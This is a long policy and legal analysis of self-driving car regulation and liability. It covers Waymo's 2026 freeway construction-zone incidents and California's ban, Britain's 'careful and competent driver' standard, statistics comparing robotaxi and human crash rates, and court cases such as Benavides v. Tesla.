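On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into Bay Area freeway lanes where crews were working. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

Waymo restricted its own freeway driving the next day. In June it decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a person inside. The recall updated their software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, four days before it finished updating the fleet. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts the return in late July, which may refer to public rides.

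The update did not solve the problem. Citing the company's later recall documents, Rivers reports that Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three on November 9. In the last of these, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

A day later, by Rivers's account, another Waymo car came up behind California Highway Patrol officers on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. They were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, and dates both events a few days earlier than Rivers does.

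On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California. A DMV spokesperson called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The DMV said the cars kept doing so after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. Waymo's cars could still use ordinary streets.

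Under the old regulations, the DMV would have had to choose between an informal agreement and stopping the whole service, as it did with Cruise. It would probably not have stopped a service that gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week over incidents in which nobody was hurt. The option to ban only freeway driving probably made it easier for the DMV to act early.

Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the closed lanes, so no road worker had a claim for damages. The threat of a future lawsuit still gave Waymo a reason to fix its software, because its parent company could pay a large verdict. Killing a road worker would also be terrible for business. Waymo stopped its freeway service in May and updated every car, which suggests that it took the risk seriously. But it misjudged when the problem was fixed, and stronger incentives do not necessarily prevent that kind of mistake.

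Under the DMV's restriction, the department decides when Waymo's cars are ready to return to freeways, which Waymo decided for itself in June. Waymo now has to give the DMV evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. If the evidence is inconclusive, the cars stay off the freeway. In a contested recall, by contrast, NHTSA would have to prove that the cars have a defect.

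Waymo replied that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving and that safety was "at the foundation of everything we do". It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That claim is hard to defend after 13 entries in April and May and 11 more incidents in the autumn, though the number of freeway miles the cars drove would help put those figures in context.

A better argument against the ban is that it may shift danger elsewhere. Waymo's cars crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers overall, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Some passengers will now choose a human driver for trips that need a freeway, and others will take longer routes on city streets, where crashes are more common per mile than on freeways. The DMV does not appear to have published an estimate of these risks. Its decision still seems reasonable,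 because a car that enters a work zone at speed could kill several people at once, and Waymo had already tried a fix that failed.

Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. The company said it wanted to evaluate its performance, and it kept testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo had good reason to stop everywhere, because its cars run similar software in every state. Also, if one had hit a road worker in Phoenix the following week, the victim's lawyer would have shown the jury California's finding.

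Waymo still had no permanent fix when it filed its November recall over closed lanes, and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). That was still the case on November 30. The DMV has given no date for lifting the restriction, which appeared to still be in force in early December.

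### Arizona's lighter approach

In Arizona, a company files a statement that its cars can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the driving system fails, along with a plan for dealing with the police. The state does not require a set number of test miles or a permit for each stage. This makes it much easier to start a service, and Waymo opened its first public service in the Phoenix area.

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned work zones six times on April 11 and 19, 2026, a month before the construction-zone incidents in the Bay Area. The company's safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix incidents on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. It is not clear that California's heavier regulation would have produced a faster response, since Waymo also stopped voluntarily after the Bay Area incidents in May.

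The difference is greater when a company wants to resume before the state thinks it should. Arizona can still intervene, as it did in March 2018, when Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's testing after one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe. But that death made news around the world. A state with a detailed permit system has staff who receive regular reports, and it has rules that let them act on a few closed-lane incidents in which nobody was hurt.

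Arizona also benefits from California's system without paying for it. Waymo was responding to an order from California when it took its driverless cars off the freeways in Phoenix in November.

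## Britain's safety test for self-driving cars and the evidence from crash rates

California's DMV asks whether a company's driverless cars pose an unreasonable risk, but doesn't specify how safe they have to be. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a benchmark that self-driving cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Proving that a car meets a performance standard like this is difficult, especially before the car has driven many miles.

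### The careful and competent driver

To pass the Act's self-driving test, a car must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The test applies to particular places and conditions, so a car might pass for motorways in daylight but not for country lanes.

The transport secretary decides whether a self-driving car passes the safety test, guided by a Statement of Safety Principles that both Houses of Parliament have to approve. The principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the cars.

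A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose impaired or distracted people drive 10% of all miles and crash five times as often per mile as everyone else. Careful drivers would then crash about 29% less often than average. A car that crashed 20% less often than average would make the roads safer but still fail the test. Nobody knows the real figures, because police record drunk drivers' crashes but not the miles they drive.

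The government published a draft of the principles in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (June 2026). It proposed that self-driving cars be as safe as a careful and competent driver, the lowest standard the Act allows. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought this too low for a machine that never gets tired. The government replied that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that demanding more than international rules require would delay the cars and their safety benefits.

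Most of the ten draft principles describe conduct rather than results. For example, self-driving cars should obey traffic laws, anticipate hazards, behave predictably and respond safely to emergency services. The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. British trials are too small to produce reliable crash rates, some police forces' collision records have gaps, and crash figures are available only after the cars are on the road.

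At the authorisation stage, the performance standard becomes something like a driving test. The agency that tests human drivers has helped adapt its examiners' framework for self-driving cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping and defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

The British government reasons that cars that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. That assumption is reasonable for people but weaker for software, which can drive smoothly for thousands of miles and then steer between traffic cones into a work zone. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a second test that measures how often dangerous situations arise in realistic traffic. Britain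 relies instead on monitoring the cars after authorisation, and the transport secretary must report every year on whether they are meeting the Act's two aims.

### Who answers for how the car drives

Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for ensuring the car continues to pass the test. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances, which makes it more likely to be able to pay damages. If the car can travel with no one in charge on board, the Act also allows for a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the trip, such as the car getting stuck outside a fire station.

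Some cars will drive themselves only part of the time and need a person who can take over. That person cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while the system is on, but still has other duties, such as insuring the car. They become responsible for the driving again if the car signals a handover with enough notice. The immunity depends on the car's authorisation, and a suspension can take effect as soon as the government notifies the company. An owner could therefore lose immunity without knowing it, so the Act requires safeguards to make that less likely.

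The transport secretary can restrict, suspend or withdraw an authorisation after a single traffic infraction, and can suspend one temporarily on suspicion alone while officials investigate. The Act also allows fines, compliance notices that order a company to fix a problem, and redress notices that order it to put right the effects. A company that withholds or falsifies safety information commits a crime, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This offence could cover conduct like Cruise's failure to mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

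### The state of the pilots

Almost none of this system was operating in late 2026. The government cannot authorise any car until the Statement of Safety Principles takes effect. The consultation on the draft closed on September 9, 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government expects the full system to be in place in the second half of 2027.

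The part of the Act that lets the government grant permits for driverless passenger services came into force early, on May 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). A service that resembles a taxi also needs consent from the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service on September 3, 2026, without using this route. Transport for London approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). A licensed driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene. The cars have ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported that the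 driverless permits were still unused the day after the launch.

### How to measure a crash rate

Britain has no driverless fleet large enough to test against the standard, so the best evidence comes from the United States. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

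| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 182 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. The estimated reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58, but it is at least 85% even allowing for chance.

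These comparisons depend on a suitable human baseline. American police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the number of vehicles in crashes was higher, at about 3.3 per million miles. A fleet's crash rate counts its own vehicles, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look over 70% worse than them.

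Location matters even more. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet with a rate of 3 would therefore be safer than human drivers in San Francisco but more dangerous than those in Phoenix. Waymo compares its cars with passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same counties, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. With this weighting, avoiding difficult neighbourhoods would not improve its score. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the available traffic counts are annual averages.

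Waymo also raises the human rate to account for unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. The airbag and serious-injury figures are not corrected for underreporting.

Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records of human crashes leave out such vehicles too. This is consistent, but it can hide harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes an October 2025 case in which a routing error sent a Waymo car that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in a lane just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more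 than 15 feet. The comparison would leave out this crash because nothing touched the Waymo. It also covers only surface streets, so it doesn't measure the safety of the freeway driving that California has since barred.

Waymo did this analysis itself, though it publishes the data and peer-reviewed journals have published the methods. In an independent study, IIHS examined 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 involving several companies' automated vehicles, and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles. IIHS found that driverless Waymos had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, very close to Waymo's own figure.

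The 68% reduction IIHS found in all police-reportable crashes is less certain, with a plausible range of about 59% to 75%. It also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. A regulator would therefore have to specify which crashes count before setting a required percentage reduction.

IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead. This works for every company that reports crashes to NHTSA, but it cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

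### How many miles are enough?

Deaths are the most important outcome and the hardest to measure. If a fleet causes r deaths per mile, and the deaths happen independently, the chance of having none in n miles is

e^(−rn)

If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a death, a regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

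American drivers have had between 1.1 and 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To show that it is below a rate of 1.2, a fleet has to drive 250 million miles without a death. Each death makes the required distance longer:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
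| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |

A fleet five times as safe as human drivers would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in 250 million miles, and so of failing to show that it is at least as safe as they are. Britain's roads are safer, with about 0.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so a fleet there would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show the same thing.

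No new company can meet such a requirement. If each of the 15 cars in the London trial drove 150 miles a day, they would take about 300 years to cover 250 million miles. Waymo's fleet, which drives about 4 million miles a week, would take over a year. By then Waymo would probably have updated its software many times, so the early miles would be evidence about an older version. Waymo combines all versions in its published crash rates because there would be too few crashes to analyse for each version separately. It relies on its safety case to decide whether a new version is ready.

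A regulator could get an answer much sooner from injury crashes, because they are more common than deaths. If human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and a new fleet is five times as safe, 2 million miles of driving would give about an 80% chance of showing that the fleet is safer. The 15 London cars could drive that far in two and a half years. But the regulator would have to assume that a fleet with few injuries will also have few deaths. That is usually true of human drivers, but software could have a fault that causes rare but deadly crashes.

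Waymo's record includes fatal crashes. In January 2025, an SUV hit several vehicles stopped at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes it as the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit him. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

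At least two of these deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles. If there were no others, the best estimate of Waymo's rate is 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles, but the 95% upper bound is 2.3. The record therefore doesn't yet prove that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. Waymo doesn't report a separate result for deaths.

Counting every crash for both Waymo and human drivers avoids having to decide who was at fault. If none of the deaths was Waymo's fault, the upper bound for deaths it caused would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles. But the human baseline would also have to leave out deaths that somebody else caused, so it would fall too.

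### Europe's numbers

The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles suggests, only as guidance, that a manufacturer might aim for no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average speed of 20 mph, that is one death per 200 million miles, about the same as Britain's present rate. A company would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to show on the road that it met this benchmark, so in practice approval depends on simulations, track tests, an audit of the company's safety management and a limited amount of real driving. As adopted, the regulation capped approvals at 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, and member states still decide where the vehicles can operate.

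An older United Nations regulation, on automated lane-keeping, instead defines human skill in numbers, using a model of how a careful driver responds when another car cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres in those 1.15 seconds. Engineers can use the model to work out which crashes a careful driver would avoid, then test whether the system avoids them too. They can do this before the car carries any passengers, but only for situations that someone has thought to model.

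The UN has drafted a much broader regulation for automated driving systems. Like Britain, it uses a competent and careful human driver as a general benchmark. Most of its detailed duties are management requirements, including a safety management system, a safety case and reports on how the cars perform in service. In June 2026 the British government expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027, if countries adopted it. Britain plans to use it when approving the vehicle itself, then assess separately whether the car can drive safely and legally on British roads.

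### What an average can hide

Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If they had also injured 20 road workers in 20 separate crashes, the figure would have been 80%. A regulator who looked only at the average would hardly notice the difference, but those 20 crashes would be an obvious reason to keep the cars out of work zones.

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varied by type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind, often at a stop sign or red light. Most of the mistakes Waymo's cars seemed to make involved stopping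 in a bad place or for too long. In one case, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

Averages are even less informative about rare disasters, because the 3/n formula assumes that deaths happen independently, but cars that share software can fail together. In early April 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped across Wuhan, China, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

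Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each week of receiving a faulty update that kills 50 people. That adds 1.25 expected deaths per 100 million miles, about as many as human drivers cause. But the fleet has a 95% chance of going a given year without such a disaster, and its record would then look excellent. To detect this kind of risk, a regulator has to examine how the company tests updates, how quickly it can reverse them and whether it releases them to a few cars first.

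Under Britain's Act, a single infraction can justify a suspension, so the government can act on one dangerous behavior without waiting for the crash rate to rise. Under the draft principles, the risk to any one group of road users also should not increase disproportionately, so fewer injuries to passengers would not make up for more injuries to cyclists.

### The cost of being too strict

Strict operating rules can also lead to more deaths if they slow the spread of cars that are safer than human drivers. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, modelled several scenarios and generally found that introducing cars only slightly safer than people would save more lives than waiting years for much better ones. In a 2026 update on its safety record, Waymo estimated that its cars prevent a serious-injury crash about every eight days. By that estimate, a rule that halved its mileage for a year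 would lead to about 23 more such crashes.

That calculation assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train, and robotaxis also drive empty between trips. At Waymo's present crash rates, the cars reduce injury crashes as long as at least 18% of their miles replace human driving. The share is probably well above 18% in Phoenix, but this is less certain in central London, where most people have good public transport.

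The argument is also much stronger against some rules than others. Requiring 250 million miles without a death before any car could carry passengers would keep every new company off the road. A rule that cars must wait for school buses would barely reduce the number of miles they drive.

By Waymo's estimate, pausing a whole fleet for a month to fix a defect would allow about four serious-injury crashes. The pause would clearly be worthwhile if the defect had a 10% chance of seriously injuring 100 people that month, but probably not if the chance was 1%. Regulators will rarely know the probability that precisely, and a fleet's average crash rate does little to help them estimate it.

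## Lawsuits and insurance claims after automated-driving crashes

A court can consider a single crash, whereas regulators need millions of miles of driving to judge a fleet by its crash rate. The court must decide whether the software helped cause the harm and how to divide the blame between the maker and anyone who was supposed to be watching the road. Both questions can be hard to answer, as in the Florida case *Benavides v. Tesla*.

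### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered and controlled the speed, but McGee had to supervise it. Autopilot kept to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and went 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck two pedestrians. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it neither warned McGee about them nor braked. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car was roughly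 45 metres away, which was too late for even an alert driver to stop.

McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking, and he settled with the victims separately. In the case against Tesla, the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective in three ways.

The plaintiffs first argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. The owner's manual said to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee switch it on anyway. The 45 mph cap suggests the software could detect the type of road, so Tesla could probably have turned its own advice into an operating rule that the car enforced.

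The second alleged defect was weak monitoring of the driver. Autopilot checked whether drivers had their hands on the wheel but not whether they were watching the road. In three months it had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention, and he often got it back by pulling over and shifting into Park, then into Drive. Tesla had records of this misuse but did little to restrict him.

The victims argued that the car should have braked for the SUV. Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped for a vehicle parked off the road if the driver was pressing the accelerator. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, adds that cars designed to brake for objects outside their lane might also brake for hazards that don't exist and be hit from behind.

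The victims' case was weakest on causation. Their experts conceded that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. But McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to consider whether defects were a "substantial factor" in the injuries. She also let the victims argue that Tesla's warnings were inadequate, partly because a driver might struggle to find them in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

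### How the jury divided the blame

In August 2025 the jury found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so the victims could not collect McGee's $86 million from Tesla, even if he could not pay it. A robotaxi has no driver, so a jury could not assign part of the fault to one.

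The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. Leaving aside legal fees and publicity, refusing made financial sense only if Tesla thought the chance of a verdict this large was below about one in four.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court does not seem to have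 ruled since.

Much of the award depends on how the court reads Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is normally three times the compensatory damages. If the cap is based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, it is about $128 million. If it is based on the full $129 million, it is $387 million, and the punitive award falls within it. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of its share of the compensatory damages, and that Florida law allows no punitive damages in this case.

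Tesla's best precedent is another Autopilot case. Jeremy Banner died in a Model 3 in Florida in 2019, and his estate wanted to seek punitive damages. A state appeals court refused to allow this in February 2025. Kuntz (2025) wrote that the estate had not shown the required level of negligence. Tesla says the two cases are practically identical.

### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim against a human driver is usually simple. The claimant has to show that the driver did something a careful person wouldn't have done, such as running a red light, and that this caused the injury. The claimant doesn't have to explain what the driver was thinking.

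A product liability claim concerns the design instead. Florida courts use two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe in foreseeable use than an ordinary buyer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. Under either test, the court judges the design by what was technically possible when the maker built the car.

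Claimants need experts to meet these tests. ClickClaims (2026) reported on a New York case in which a woman said a faulty touchscreen had made her lose control of a 2021 Tesla. The judge dismissed the claim because she had no expert testimony to support it. For an injury such as a broken wrist, hiring an expert to study a carmaker's software can easily cost more than the claim is worth.

William Widen, a law professor, and Koopman have proposed a cheaper way to decide liability for driverless-car crashes. A court would treat the software as if it were a driver and make the manufacturer pay if a careful human would not have driven that way. If a robotaxi ran a red light, the victim would need a video of the junction rather than an analysis of the code. This seems a sensible default for ordinary driving mistakes. It would have helped less in *Benavides*, where a human was legally the driver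 and the parties disputed whether Tesla should have let him rely on the software.

### Who has the logs

Investigators can use a car's logs to settle questions that witness testimony can't. In June 2026, a Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that the driver said Autopilot was on and that the family sued both him and Tesla. A month later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major crashes, found that he had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The family can still argue that the design made the mistake more likely, but their case against Tesla is now much harder to make.

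Without the data, the victims in *Benavides* would have had little evidence that the car had detected the SUV, or that Autopilot had locked McGee out so many times. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash, and that a specialist working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. The victims' lawyers told the jury that Tesla had tried to hide it. Tesla denies this and says the judge found neither bad faith nor any harm to the victims' case.

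The company being sued shouldn't be the only one that can read the evidence. In California, driverless cars must record sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and companies must keep the data for three years. That is long enough for most claimants, but Angulo sued Tesla three years and four months after his crash.

### How long cases take

| Crash | Outcome | Time since the crash |
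|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe, March 2018 | Safety driver pleaded guilty, July 2023 | 5 years 4 months |
| Tesla on Autopilot, Key Largo, April 2019 | Jury verdict, August 2025 | 6 years 3 months |
| Tesla on Autopilot, California, February 2023 | Confidential settlement, September 2026 | 3 years 6 months |
| Tesla on Full Self-Driving, Arizona, November 2023 | Confidential settlement, reported July 2026 | 2 years 7 months |

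Tesla had already changed both Autopilot and its driver monitoring by the time of the *Benavides* verdict. The threat of a verdict may deter carelessness, but a verdict that comes this late gives companies little useful guidance. California's DMV, by contrast, took Waymo's driverless cars off freeways within days of the incidents that prompted the restriction.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she walked a bicycle across the road at night. Prosecutors charged the car's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

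Wamsley reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that another prosecutor had already decided there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter less than two weeks after the crash, so no civil jury examined its decisions either.

The NTSB found that the main cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, but it also criticised Uber's approach to safety. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

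A civil jury could have divided the blame between Vasquez and Uber, as the Florida jury did with McGee and Tesla. A criminal court has to consider each defendant separately and needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt. That makes it easier to convict the person who looked away than a company whose many employees each made part of the decision. Vasquez failed at her job, but she could not fix the software or bring back the second crew member.

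### When breaking a rule proves negligence

Breaking a safety rule can help establish liability in a lawsuit. In many American states, breaking one without a good excuse is negligence in itself, a doctrine called negligence per se. The claimant doesn't have to show what a careful person would have done, because the legislature has already decided that. California presumes negligence but lets the defendant rebut the presumption, while Florida treats a traffic violation only as evidence of negligence.

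The rule must be meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an English case of 1874, a shipowner had broken a rule that required pens for livestock, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. The claimant lost because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading. The owner of the burned building near Powell Street would probably pass this test, since the 15-foot rule exists to let fire engines out.

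Courts also excuse some violations. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), a brother and sister were walking along a New York highway with their backs to the nearest traffic when a car hit them. The law required pedestrians to walk on the side facing oncoming cars, but traffic on that side was much heavier. New York's highest court held that they were not automatically negligent for choosing the safer side.

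A company can apply the same reasoning when it programs exceptions to traffic rules. It has a good excuse if its car crosses a solid line to avoid a child. Tesla's rolling stop would have been difficult to defend this way if a car using it had hit a cyclist, because a full stop would have been no more dangerous. The company could also face punitive damages because someone chose to write the exception, and Florida allows such damages for conscious disregard of other people's safety. Engineers who program a car to break a rule should record why obeying it would be worse.

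Over Tesla's objection, Judge Bloom let the *Benavides* jury hear about other Autopilot crashes as evidence of what Tesla knew. Lawyers may try to use a company's earlier notices of noncompliance from California in the same way, so a notice that carries no fine could still cost the company money.

### When obeying a rule is not enough

Obeying the rules is usually only evidence of care. A car driving at the 65 mph limit in thick fog may be obeying the sign, but a careful driver would slow down. The federal law on vehicle safety standards expressly says that meeting a standard does not exempt a carmaker from liability. This matters especially for automated driving, because regulators have written few detailed standards for it. For example, Tesla could truthfully say that no federal rule required it to watch McGee's eyes with a camera.

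A carmaker can be liable even if its competitors were no better. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided if they had heard the forecast on working radios. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Florida's state-of-the-art rule protects carmakers from having to do what was impossible, not what was merely unusual.

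Complying with standards protects a company more from punitive damages than from having to pay compensation. Tesla argues that Banner's estate lost its punitive claim because the car met industry and regulatory standards, and that the punitive claim in *Benavides* should fail for the same reason. If the appeals court agrees, a company that follows every standard could still have to compensate people but would rarely face punitive damages.

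In a few cases, a rule blocks a lawsuit altogether. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a 1987 Honda argued that it should have had an airbag. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint while airbags were new. A federal rule on driverless cars could have the same effect if regulators meant it to leave a design choice open.

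### What insurance claims show

Most crashes lead to an insurance claim rather than a trial. Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, have used these claims to compare driverless cars with human drivers. Waymo (2023) reported that in their first study, its cars had no injury claims over 3.8 million miles and 76% fewer property damage claims per mile than human drivers.

The second study covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo (2024) describes a baseline for human drivers drawn from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. The claim counts below come from Waymo's summary, which Human Progress quotes. The last column shows how much the reductions could vary by chance if the human figures are exact.

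| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

Both injury claims were still open. Waymo and Swiss Re do not appear to have published a larger study since, although Waymo's fleet has now driven more than ten times as far.

Claims have some advantages over police records. Insurers have more consistent reporting standards, as Insurance Journal explained when the first study came out, and people report more crashes to them than to the police. But liability claims measure fault rather than harm. If a Waymo stops awkwardly and another car rear-ends it, the other driver's insurer will usually pay. Waymo's cameras also help it defeat weak claims more easily than ordinary drivers can. On the other hand, people may be quicker to claim against a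 company they know can pay.

The study also gives a rough idea of how strongly ordinary claims motivate a company. If an injury claim costs $27,000 on average and a property claim $6,500, human drivers would generate claims of almost 5 cents a mile, and Waymo less than half a cent. Waymo would save about 4.3 cents a mile, so a verdict like the one in *Benavides* would wipe out the savings from 5.6 billion miles, or 27 years of driving at Waymo's present pace. Rare large verdicts probably matter more to such a company than everyday claims do.

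### Paying the victim first

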